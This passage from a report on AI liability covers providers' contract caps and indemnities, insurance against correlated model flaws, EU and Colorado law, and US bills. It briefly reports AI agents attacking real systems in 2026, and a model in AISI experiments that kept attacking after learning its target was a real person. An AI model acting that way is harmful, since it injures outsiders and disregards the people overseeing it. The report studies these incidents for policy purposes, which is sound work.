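Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in late November 2026, cap what Anthropic and a customer can owe each other at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, apart from indemnities. The cap applies to negligence and product liability claims as well as breaches of contract, and the terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports the same twelve-month cap in OpenAI's agreement of January 2026. OpenAI's cap does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's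 terms make no such exception, though the law may impose one.

Suppose the software company pays the provider two cents for each summary and produces a million a year, so its fees come to $20,000. If the patient wins $100,000 from the company because of a fault in the model, the company can recover at most $20,000 from the provider. It may recover nothing if an arbitrator treats the patient's damages as an indirect loss. A firm that spent $20,000 generating advertising slogans would have the same cap, because the cap depends on spending, not on how much harm an error could do.

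The table compares these terms with those of Google Cloud and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. It also includes DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that comes with the MIT licence, according to SAMexpert (2026). That licence lets anyone use and modify the model.

| Provider and date of terms | Cap on what it owes the deployer | Promise of quality | What it covers for the deployer | What the deployer must cover for it |
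|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Twelve months' fees | None | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to the deployer's inputs or to prohibited uses |
| OpenAI, January 2026 for the cap, May 2025 for the promise and the deployer's indemnity, November 2026 for output | Twelve months' fees | The service will match its documentation | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to the deployer's application, content or breaches |
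| Google Cloud, July 2026 | Capped | None for accuracy | Intellectual property claims, for listed services | Claims arising from breaches of its rules on use |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Set in a separate licence agreement | None for uses where a failure could injure someone | Intellectual property claims, if the deployer installs safeguards | All claims from such uses, without limit |
| DeepSeek-R1, MIT licence | Owes nothing | None | Nothing | Nothing |

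The indemnities that deployers give providers vary the most. The one in Anthropic's terms covers claims "related to" the customer's inputs. A patient's record is an input, so Anthropic could argue that the clause covers a claim brought by the patient, although an arbitrator might think it was meant for cases such as a customer uploading stolen data.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires customers to cover any third-party claim related to their applications, with no exception for errors that began in the model. If a jury awarded $100,000 and put 30 percent of the fault on OpenAI, the customer would still have to pay the full amount.

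Microsoft goes further for what it calls high-risk use, meaning any use in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone. The customer must cover every claim without a cap, even one alleging that Microsoft was negligent. The customer must also design its application to keep people reasonably safe when the service fails. For the summariser, this would probably mean building the screen that shows the original allergy entry.

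### Why copyright is different

Providers accept some risk on behalf of deployers. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI covers API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, and the earlier agreement puts no cap on this cover. Customers lose it if they switched off safety features, should have known the output was infringing, or modified the output. Products still in testing are not covered.

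Microsoft also requires customers to install the safeguards listed in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Google covers only paid use, according to a clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, and only the services it names. In April 2026, those services included its main Gemini models (Google Cloud, 2026).

These promises work much like the rule that makes a provider strictly liable unless the deployer was careless. But in a contract the provider writes down the required precautions beforehand, so the deployer doesn't have to guess what a court will expect. A provider could make a similar promise for injuries, for example to pay for those caused by omitted allergies as long as the deployer displayed the original entry. None of the terms in the table include such a promise.

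One reason may be that the copyright promise costs less than it appears to. An author who objects to a model's training data can sue the provider directly, so the provider already faces much of this risk. Customers also have no way to check the training data, whereas they can check at least a sample of summaries against the record.

### How the terms have changed since 2023

Terms were generally harsher in October 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared those of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five disclaimed any promise of quality and refused to pay for most kinds of damage. Most limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price the customer had paid. Anthropic had the broadest indemnity, which required business customers to cover essentially any claim related to their API access, even if they had followed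 the terms.

Anthropic has since narrowed that indemnity. It also began covering copyright claims against API customers on 1 January 2024, according to an announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*.

OpenAI's terms have probably changed less than the comparison suggests. The institute looked at the Terms of Use, but OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already governed the API in August 2023. A later version of the *Business terms* contains both the twelve-month cap and the indemnity for customers' applications.

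Supporters of placing the EU AI Act's duties only on the last firm in the chain expected that firm to demand guarantees from its model provider, which would put pressure on the provider to improve safety. The Future of Life Institute tested this argument in a review and found that providers gave no such guarantees. Providers' current terms still include no guarantee of accuracy.

Other AI companies use similar terms. TermScout, a contract analysis company, found in 2025 that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only a third covered customers against intellectual property claims. Deployers can also pass risk to their own customers. IPsoft, which sells automation software to businesses, leaves its customers to verify the output of its AI features and does not cover infringement claims over that output. A clinic that bought a summariser on similar terms would have little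 recourse against the seller or the model provider.

### Market power or something else?

The Future of Life Institute blames these terms on unequal bargaining power, since most deployers are too small to negotiate. That is plausible for the software company with thirty employees. But caps based on twelve months' fees are also common in ordinary business software, including in markets with many sellers, and Hua and Spier point out that competing sellers can have reasons to disclaim liability.

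A second explanation is that deployers know more about how they use a model. This fits the basic division quite well, since the provider covers claims about its training data, which only it knows, and the deployer covers claims about the use it chooses. But this difference in knowledge does not explain why Microsoft's customers should pay for Microsoft's negligence.

Agents also fit this explanation badly. OpenAI makes customers responsible for supervising its agents and for whatever the agents do on their behalf. Yet one model continued its attack even after AISI's researchers edited its notes to make clear that it was attacking a real person. Supervision can prevent some of this conduct, but the provider's training seems to matter at least as much.

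The third possibility is that no provider could afford to pay for injuries caused by a flaw in all its customers' products. A cap would then protect the provider from ruin, and it could benefit everyone if the provider would otherwise stop selling to clinics. The copyright promises weaken this explanation, because every customer's output also depends on a single training set, which could produce many claims at once.

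Contracts with large buyers could help distinguish between these explanations, but few are public. The software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026 without disclosing its terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026).

One exception is the version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved in April 2026 for its own purchases. Under it, the government owes OpenAI no indemnity, and the cap does not apply to deaths or injuries caused by the supplier's negligence.

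The law explains at least some of the terms in OpenAI's agreement with the US government, even though they look like the result of a big customer's bargaining power. American federal agencies generally can't promise open-ended indemnities, whoever the supplier is. The supplier is called "Licensor" in the exception to the liability cap for injuries and OpenAI in the rest of the agreement, so the government probably inserted its usual wording. The agreement shows that OpenAI would accept uncapped liability for negligent injuries rather than lose this customer, but not that it could afford to do the same for everyone.

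Competition alone does not seem to produce generous terms. DeepSeek's model is among the cheapest available and comes with no protection, although a firm that gives its model away has little income from which to pay claims. Google Cloud also disclaims all liability for the open and third-party models it hosts. Comparing competing hosts of the same open model would better test the effect of competition, since their terms differ but the model is the same.

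The most useful evidence would be the price of a higher liability cap. If providers refused to sell one at any price, the risk might be uninsurable. If they sold one to anyone for roughly the expected cost of claims, the standard cap would be a harmless default that deployers could pay to change. If large customers got a higher cap free and small ones couldn't buy one, market power would be the most likely explanation.

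### The patient did not sign

A contractual liability cap limits what the software company can recover from the provider, but it doesn't bind an injured patient, who can sue either firm for the full damages the law allows her. She also isn't bound by the arbitration clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which send disputes to private hearings. Those clauses still affect the public, because they let a provider and a deployer settle who pays for an injury without a published court decision.

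A deployer's promise to indemnify the provider can reduce what an injured patient recovers if the deployer is short of money. Suppose the deployer has $20,000, the provider is 30 percent at fault, and the court applies proportionate liability. Without an indemnity, the patient collects $30,000 from the provider and $20,000 from the deployer. With one, the provider pays its $30,000 and then claims it back from the deployer, which also owes the patient the other $70,000. If the two claims rank equally in bankruptcy, the patient gets $14,000 of the deployer's money and the provider gets $6,000. The indemnity therefore reduces the patient's total recovery from $50,000 to $44,000.

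Some laws void indemnities of this kind. Where they are valid, a deployer's promise to cover unlimited losses protects the provider only up to the amount the deployer can pay.

The terms may also become evidence. Anthropic requires customers to tell their users that factual statements in the output need independent checking. A provider could cite such a requirement to show that it had warned the deployer, though it is much less specific than Du Pont's letter about Teflon. OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but the same document contains terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, which would make it harder to argue that medical use was the customer's own choice.

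### Insuring the deployer

Insurance could solve the patient's problem without involving the provider. If the software company has a policy that pays the full $100,000, the patient receives that amount even though the company has only $20,000 of its own.

But small firms have little reason to buy that much cover. In the earlier example, each clinic brings $100 of expected harm a year, and the company can lose only a fifth of any claim, so it expects to pay $20. A policy covering the whole loss would cost at least $100 per clinic, so the company would not buy one unless the law, its customers or its model provider required it. Suppliers of implant materials demanded proof of insurance in the 1990s, and model providers could do the same. Anthropic's standard terms don't require insurance, but they do require customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use the model.

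Ordinary business policies may also exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury. Technology companies often hold a second policy for professional mistakes, but many of these policies exclude bodily injury too, so the maker of the summariser could hold both and still not be covered for the patient's injury.

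Some insurers have started selling specialist policies for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool first, so the insurers have some idea of how it normally performs.

### One flaw in a thousand policies

Insurance is cheap when accidents are unrelated, because an insurer can predict its total claims. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 deployers has a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of a $100,000 accident. An insurer covering them all would need about $500,000 in reserve, enough for five claims. If investors want an extra 10 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $50 per deployer. Adding $100 for expected claims brings the premium to about $150 before running costs.

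If the 1,000 deployers share a model with one hidden flaw, all the claims arrive in the same year. The expected loss is still $100 per deployer, but the insurer now needs $100 million in reserve. At the same 10 percent, this adds $10,000 to each premium. Insurers can lower the cost by selling part of the risk to investors who hold many unrelated risks, or by capping the total they pay for any single flaw. A $1 million cap reduces the premium to about $101, nearly all of it for the reserve, but if the flaw causes harm, patients collect only 1 percent of their losses.

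Concentration among providers makes this worse. If the deployers were spread equally over four models with unrelated flaws, the insurer would need only $25 million, and the premium without a limit would be about $2,600 instead of $10,100. This is optimistic because models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes.

A cap on the provider's liability also limits what a deployer's insurer can recover. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue anyone else responsible, which is how the cost of a faulty part gets back to the firm that made it. But the insurer would be bound by the cap in the deployer's contract. Suppose a flaw in a model caused $100 million in losses across 1,000 deployers covered by the same insurer, and each deployer's contract capped the provider's liability at the $20,000 the deployer had paid in fees. The insurer could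 recover at most $20 million from the provider, even if the provider caused the whole loss. Premiums would have to cover the rest, and the provider would have less reason to remove the flaw.

### Can insurers make AI safer?

Insurance normally weakens the incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by charging careful customers less, inspecting them, or refusing to pay those who break the policy's conditions. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, though the company did not fund the research.

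According to Trout, how much insurance can improve incentives depends on how badly they were working before anyone bought it. In the clinic example, a software company with $20,000 saves only $6 a clinic by building the $20 allergy screen, so it doesn't build it, and insurance at a flat price can hardly make it less careful. If the law required full cover and the insurer took $30 off the premium for firms with the screen, the company would build it. A solvent company would build the screen without insurance, and flat-price insurance would remove its reason to do so.

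Trout expects little improvement for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own customers, because the customers' reactions already encourage care. The greatest potential lies in catastrophes that harm outsiders. Among the companies building the most advanced models, Trout identifies several reasons for too little care:

- Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals benefit from it without paying.
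- Companies race for market share.
- One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). A developer could not satisfy the law with an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still bear the risk itself. Trout does not expect such a specialised insurer to form without a law. The proposal would work best if liability fell on one party or did not require proof of fault. This resembles the nuclear scheme, except that the firm that designed the technology would pay instead of the firm that operates it.

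Deployers would still need ordinary insurance for routine errors. The omitted allergy fits Trout's framework poorly because the patient is an outsider to the provider and can't punish it by taking her business elsewhere, yet each injury is far too small to count as a catastrophe. However, a shared flaw could cause a thousand such errors, which together could add up to a very large loss.

Critics doubt that insurers would regulate AI risk well. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), as Trout summarises them, give examples of insurers that failed to control moral hazard, charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. AI risk is especially hard to price because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Governments might also rely on insurers and put off regulating directly.

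A single insurer would not need to undercut rivals, which answers one of these criticisms. But it would add another dominant supplier to an already concentrated market, and a start-up might be unable to operate without cover from a body its largest competitors owned. Ownership by the developers would have mixed effects on safety. Each developer would pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist on strict inspections of them. But each would bear only part of the cost of its own accidents, so the insurer would have to charge dangerous developers noticeably more to keep them careful, and those developers would have a vote on the premiums.

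## Statutes and bills that divide AI liability

A legislature can override the contract between a provider and a deployer, decide which firm a victim may sue, and void indemnities that shift losses to downstream firms. The European Union has written such rules for products in general, and Colorado has written them for discrimination by automated systems. Members of the US Congress had proposed several more by October 2026, but Congress had passed none.

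### Europe's revised product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that did not mention software. Software now counts as a product, so a person injured by a program can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. She still has to prove that the program was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. The Directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool has to rely on other laws.

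The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 law continues to govern older ones. Courts may have to decide whether a new version of an existing model is a new product.

Suppose the clinic is in France and the patient's losses come to €100,000. The software company is the manufacturer of the summariser. The provider is the manufacturer of a component, a category that includes intangible items and any digital service a product needs to work. If the model omits allergies when summarising long records in every product, both firms are liable. If the software company's 150-word limit caused the omission, the provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product, much as it could under the American component parts rule. The software company is liable in both cases, because a manufacturer is responsible for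 defects in the components it builds in.

The patient can collect the whole €100,000 from either liable firm. The doctor's failure to check the record does not reduce what the firms owe her.

The Directive also makes proof easier for the patient. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the firms to disclose evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if they refuse. The court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the link is likely. The firms can rebut these presumptions.

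If the software company can pay, she does not need to find out whether the model or the word limit caused the omission, because the company is liable for both. The two firms hold most of the records and can argue about the cause afterwards. If the software company has only €20,000, though, she has to claim against the provider as well, and must show that the model itself was defective.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence does not cover defects caused by software updates within the manufacturer's control, including updates by others that it authorises or accepts. If the software company tests the summariser in March and accepts a new model version in April, it is liable for a defect in the new version. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and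 technical knowledge of the time. A provider might use it for a previously unknown kind of failure, but it is unlikely to cover omissions that a test on a few thousand long records would reveal.

A firm that has compensated the patient can seek recourse from the other liable firm under national law. No contract can limit what the firms owe the patient, but the Directive does not generally forbid terms that limit what they owe each other. Suppose the software company pays her €100,000 and the provider's fair share is €30,000. If the provider's terms cap its liability at the year's fees of €20,000 and national law enforces the cap, the software company bears €80,000.

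The Directive lets a manufacturer that builds in software from a small enterprise agree by contract to give up its recourse against that supplier. Under EU definitions, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets. This would help the summariser's maker if a large medical records company built the tool into its own product. It does not help the maker against its model provider, because the exception protects small suppliers and the leading model providers are large. A lawyer could argue that by naming small suppliers the Directive implies that large ones cannot obtain the same waiver, but the text leaves this open.

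The Directive does not cover free open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers may not qualify for this exemption, because supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is also liable.

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026 and may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the Directive allows. They can remove the defence for undiscoverable defects under certain conditions. They also set the details of recourse and may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, preferably without public money. A French patient and a German patient with the same injury could therefore recover different amounts.

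### Firms that modify a model

Under the Directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. It is not liable for defects in the parts it did not change. The difficulty is deciding which changes to a model are substantial.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems instead of awarding damages, but it raises a similar question about when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must document how it built and tested the model and give firms that build on the model the information they need. According to Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a firm that fine-tunes a model may acquire similar duties, limited mainly to documenting its own changes, but the threshold for acquiring them is unclear.

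The EU's AI Office has proposed a threshold of one third of the original model's training computation. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier would need to use about 10²⁵ to reach it. A company with thirty employees that fine-tunes a model on good clinical summaries would use far less.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would add a test of whether the change creates or increases a risk. Under this test, ordinary instructions to the model and light fine-tuning would usually leave the deployer's status unchanged, but fine-tuning on biased or risky data would count as a substantial change even if it took little computing power. This seems more sensible than counting operations, since a small amount of training can weaken a safeguard, but a firm would find it harder to know in advance whether its change was substantial. They also argue that a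 firm that becomes a provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a manufacturer under the Directive.

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by comparing the original model with the modified one. If the harmful output appears only after the modification, the modifier should pay. If the original model already produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider should pay. Both may be jointly liable if the modification made an existing risk worse. In the earlier hypothetical test of 1,000 records, the model's own fault produced 20 omissions and adding the word limit raised the total to 90, so both firms would be liable. The comparison requires the original model, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models.

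Harms outside the Directive, such as discrimination and defamation, fall under national law, which usually requires victims to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, then withdrew it. Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal potentially hasty and want the proposal revived. National courts can fill part of the gap. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it learned that its search engine was suggesting defamatory terms next to a person's name. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same reasoning to language models and to firms that adapt them. This duty gives providers a reason to respond to complaints, but not to look for faults before anyone complains.

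### Colorado replaces its AI law

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. In 2025, legislators trying to revise the law considered making both jointly and severally liable for discrimination, but they could not agree and postponed the law instead. In April 2026, a large AI developer challenged the 2024 law in federal court with the support of the US Department of Justice, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

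Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It drops the duty of reasonable care. In a discrimination case, the court divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If a rejected job applicant wins $100,000 and the court puts 40 percent of the fault on the company that built the screening software and 60 percent on the employer, the software company owes $40,000 and the employer owes $60,000. The applicant will probably bear whatever either firm cannot pay.

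Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the law as ruling out joint and several liability. The law's wording is a little weaker, because it creates no such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". An applicant could still argue that an older Colorado rule makes both the developer and the deployer liable for the whole loss.

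The protection for unintended uses may matter more to providers. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, marketed, documented or contracted for. The supplier of a component, such as a foundation model, counts as a developer only if it designed or marketed the component for such systems, and not if another firm built the component into one without the supplier's actual knowledge. The law also excludes conversational tools if nobody markets them for these decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use.

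A provider can therefore avoid most of the law by forbidding customers to use its model for hiring and not asking what they do with it. Any rule that depends on actual knowledge has this weakness. One argument for the shield is that a provider has no practical way to test for discrimination in a use it has ruled out. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* (2026) advises developers to state their intended uses clearly. A provider that lists hiring as an intended use will have to tell deployers about known limitations and significant updates.

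Colorado also voids contract terms under which one firm indemnifies another for the other's own discriminatory acts. In the example, a promise by the employer to pay the software company's $40,000 share would be void, whatever the employer's bargaining power. A developer that has provided the required documentation can still be indemnified for unintended uses, and either firm may still buy insurance. Goodwin expects the ban to encourage testing, since neither firm can pass its share of liability to the other.

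None of this would help the patient with the penicillin allergy. Her claim is for an injury, not discrimination, and the law exempts tools that only summarise information for a person to review.

### Bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. The bill would let victims and state attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, and, under strict liability, defects that make a product unreasonably dangerous. In design cases, the victim would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

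A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer if the developer was a party to the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and could then seek repayment from it.

This rule reverses Hay and Spier's residual liability, in which the firm using the product pays first and the manufacturer covers the rest. It fits a market in which large providers supply small deployers, because the provider is usually the firm that can pay. But it would make a model from a foreign company or a failing start-up riskier to use, since the deployer would have to pay any claims the provider didn't. A deployer might then choose an established American provider, which would add to that provider's market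 power.

The bill's definitions fit a chain of one developer and one user better than they fit the clinic case. The summariser is itself an AI system, so the software company is probably a developer, liable for its own word limit. If a court treated the company as a deployer, it would be liable for the limit only if the limit were a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Providers expect customers to write their own instructions, so the limit might not qualify, and the patient could have no claim under the bill against either firm. The clause on joint fault is also puzzling, because it would make each firm jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which reads like proportionate liability.

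The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or limit liability unreasonably. The ban might cover liability caps set at twelve months' fees, depending on what a court considered unreasonable. The bill has two Republican cosponsors, one Democratic cosponsor and one independent cosponsor. The American Institute of Physics' *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill since its introduction.

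Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their AI with clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documentation of the model's abilities and limits, and the protection would not cover reckless conduct. The doctor who trusted the summary would remain responsible under malpractice law. De Chiara and colleagues' model partly supports this approach, because user liability works well when users can see how accurate a system is. But a doctor is unlikely to learn from an AI model's general documentation how often one company's summaries omit allergies.

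After AI agents attacked real systems in the summer of 2026, Hawley called for new rules at a Senate hearing on 30 September, a position at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The next day, Graham reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Holding both liable for hacking makes sense because, in AISI's experiments, the choice of model and the tester's instructions each affected whether an attack continued. Criminal liability also deters people whose companies are too poor to pay damages, though it doesn't compensate the victim.

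On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties, such as patients, have the strongest case for this help because neither contracts nor competition protects them. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

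Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a broader bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, companies could challenge those decisions in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. As of September 2026, the senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether victims could claim damages for a breach of the duty or whether laws like Colorado's would survive. A separate discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would place a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

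### Relying on the law that already exists

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, support making developers pay for unsafe products, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the consequences for companies that don't.

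This approach lets judges treat a hospital tool differently from an agent that attacks a website, and Congress does not have to guess how either will work in five years. But lawyers told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and few precedents settle how careful developers must be or how much responsibility falls on users. Courts can take a long time to settle these questions when the main cases end in settlements, as *Garcia* did. In the meantime, the firms divide much of the liability through providers' standard contracts.

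### Should the provider or the user pay?

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would treat the developer of an advanced model as its manufacturer. If a defective model caused harm, any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a direct enough cause would be jointly and severally liable. The court would divide the loss among them according to how much each contributed to the harm, what access each had to information about the model's risks, and how close each was to the harm. A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and ordinary instructions would not count as substantial alteration.

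The bill would void promises to indemnify a developer but not a developer's promises to indemnify its customers. Colorado's ban covers both. The bill's one-way ban responds to unequal bargaining power, but it would also block sensible bargains. For example, a large bank might agree to bear the losses from its own use of a model in return for a lower price, and it might be the firm best able to prevent them. Limiting the ban to standard contracts with small customers would allow that agreement.

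Developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. This would reduce developers' incentive to avoid creating evidence, although they would still have a reason to avoid tests whose results might look bad.

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that training and using advanced AI should be treated as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Companies would then be liable for harm even if they had been careful. He also proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) for smaller accidents that could have become disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

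Suppose 99 of every 100 failures of a certain kind cause $1 million of harm each and the other causes $100 billion. A company that can pay only $10 billion would ignore the remaining $90 billion when deciding how much to spend on safety. Adding about $909 million to the damages in each of the 99 smaller cases ($90 billion divided by 99) would make the company take the whole harm into account. The company would pay these damages while it still exists, which solves the problem of suing it after a catastrophe.

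The method depends on knowing the odds of an event that has never happened. If the true chance were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the right addition would be about $9 million, and a court that assumed one in 100 could destroy a useful company over a minor accident. The U.S. Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation will seldom be constitutional, and here the multiple is 909. Insurance premiums might therefore be a more practical way to charge for the risk, though insurers would face the same uncertainty. Like Trout's insurance scheme, Weil's proposal does little about everyday errors such as the missing allergy.

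a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* makes the case for holding users responsible. Users would presumptively be liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the fault clearly lay with the developer, for example because it had designed the product for wrongdoing. Each defendant would pay only its own share. Lawmakers would consider caps on damages and a time limit on claims, modelled on the vaccine and small aircraft laws. As an investor in AI companies, a16z would gain from lower liability.

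a16z accepts that developers can change a model and users cannot, but argues that the changes may be too blunt. To stop a few people from extracting illegal content, a provider might refuse whole categories of questions or make every answer more generic, and everyone else would lose useful features. Liability for later misuse would also discourage companies from releasing open models, which they cannot control afterwards. And legal risk could create what a16z calls a "liability cartel", in which only the largest companies can afford to be sued. A leading provider could absorb the $2 million cost of defending a case, but a start-up might have to close even if it won.

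These arguments are strongest for deliberate misuse, such as using a chatbot to write fraudulent letters, where the fraudster is an obvious person to hold responsible. But nobody misused the summariser, and the doctor did not ask it to leave out an allergy. a16z accepts that medicine may need special rules. Its presumption also leaves the software company's position unclear, because that company is both a user of the model and the developer of the tool.

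The cartel argument is stronger for start-ups that train their own models, which strict provider liability would hurt. Start-ups that build on someone else's model would often gain, because victims would have a wealthier firm to sue. Proportionate liability protects both kinds from paying for others' faults, but it leaves victims undercompensated whenever one firm cannot pay. Lawmakers could instead exempt small firms from joint liability and keep it for large providers, which would address a16z's concern without leaving victims undercompensated.

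The aircraft law is also a doubtful model for software that its maker can keep improving. a16z's proposal to protect companies that promptly report failures to a federal agency is more promising, since companies would risk less by looking for failures. It would work best if the report could not be used as evidence but victims could still bring their claims.

### Where supplier size enters the rules

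No rule in the table requires a court to measure market power, which would take a long economic inquiry in every injury case. Lawmakers have used simpler substitutes, such as the number of employees, the amount of computation used in training, or a ban on certain contract terms. These can be poor proxies for market power, since a provider that trains a very large model may have little power over price, while a smaller provider may have customers who cannot leave. The table omits the CLAIM Act, the Hawley-Murphy bill and the two duty-of-care drafts because their reported terms do not divide the loss between firms.

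| Rule | Who pays | Standard | Jointly? | Can contracts shift the loss? | Does size or market power matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Maker of the product; maker of a defective component | Strict liability for defects | Yes | Not against the victim; between firms, national law decides | Small software suppliers can obtain a waiver of recourse |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (discrimination only) | Developer and deployer, but the developer only for intended uses | Existing discrimination law | No, unless existing law allows it | Indemnities for a firm's own discrimination are void, with an exception for unintended uses | No |
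| AI LEAD Act | Developer; deployer if it modifies or misuses the system, or if the developer cannot pay | Negligence and strict liability for defects | Unclear | Developers cannot unreasonably limit liability | No |
| RISE Act | The professional who uses the AI | Existing malpractice law | Rarely, since the developer is usually immune | Little is left to shift | No |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developer, distributor and deployer | Product liability | Yes | Promises to indemnify the developer are void | Targets developers of advanced models, partly by training computation |
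| Weil's proposal | Firms that train and use advanced AI | Strict liability, plus punitive damages | Ordinary tort rules | Compulsory insurance spreads it | Depends on how dangerous the model is |
| a16z's proposal | User, unless the developer is clearly at fault | Existing law, with caps considered | No | Left to the firms | Aims to protect start-ups |
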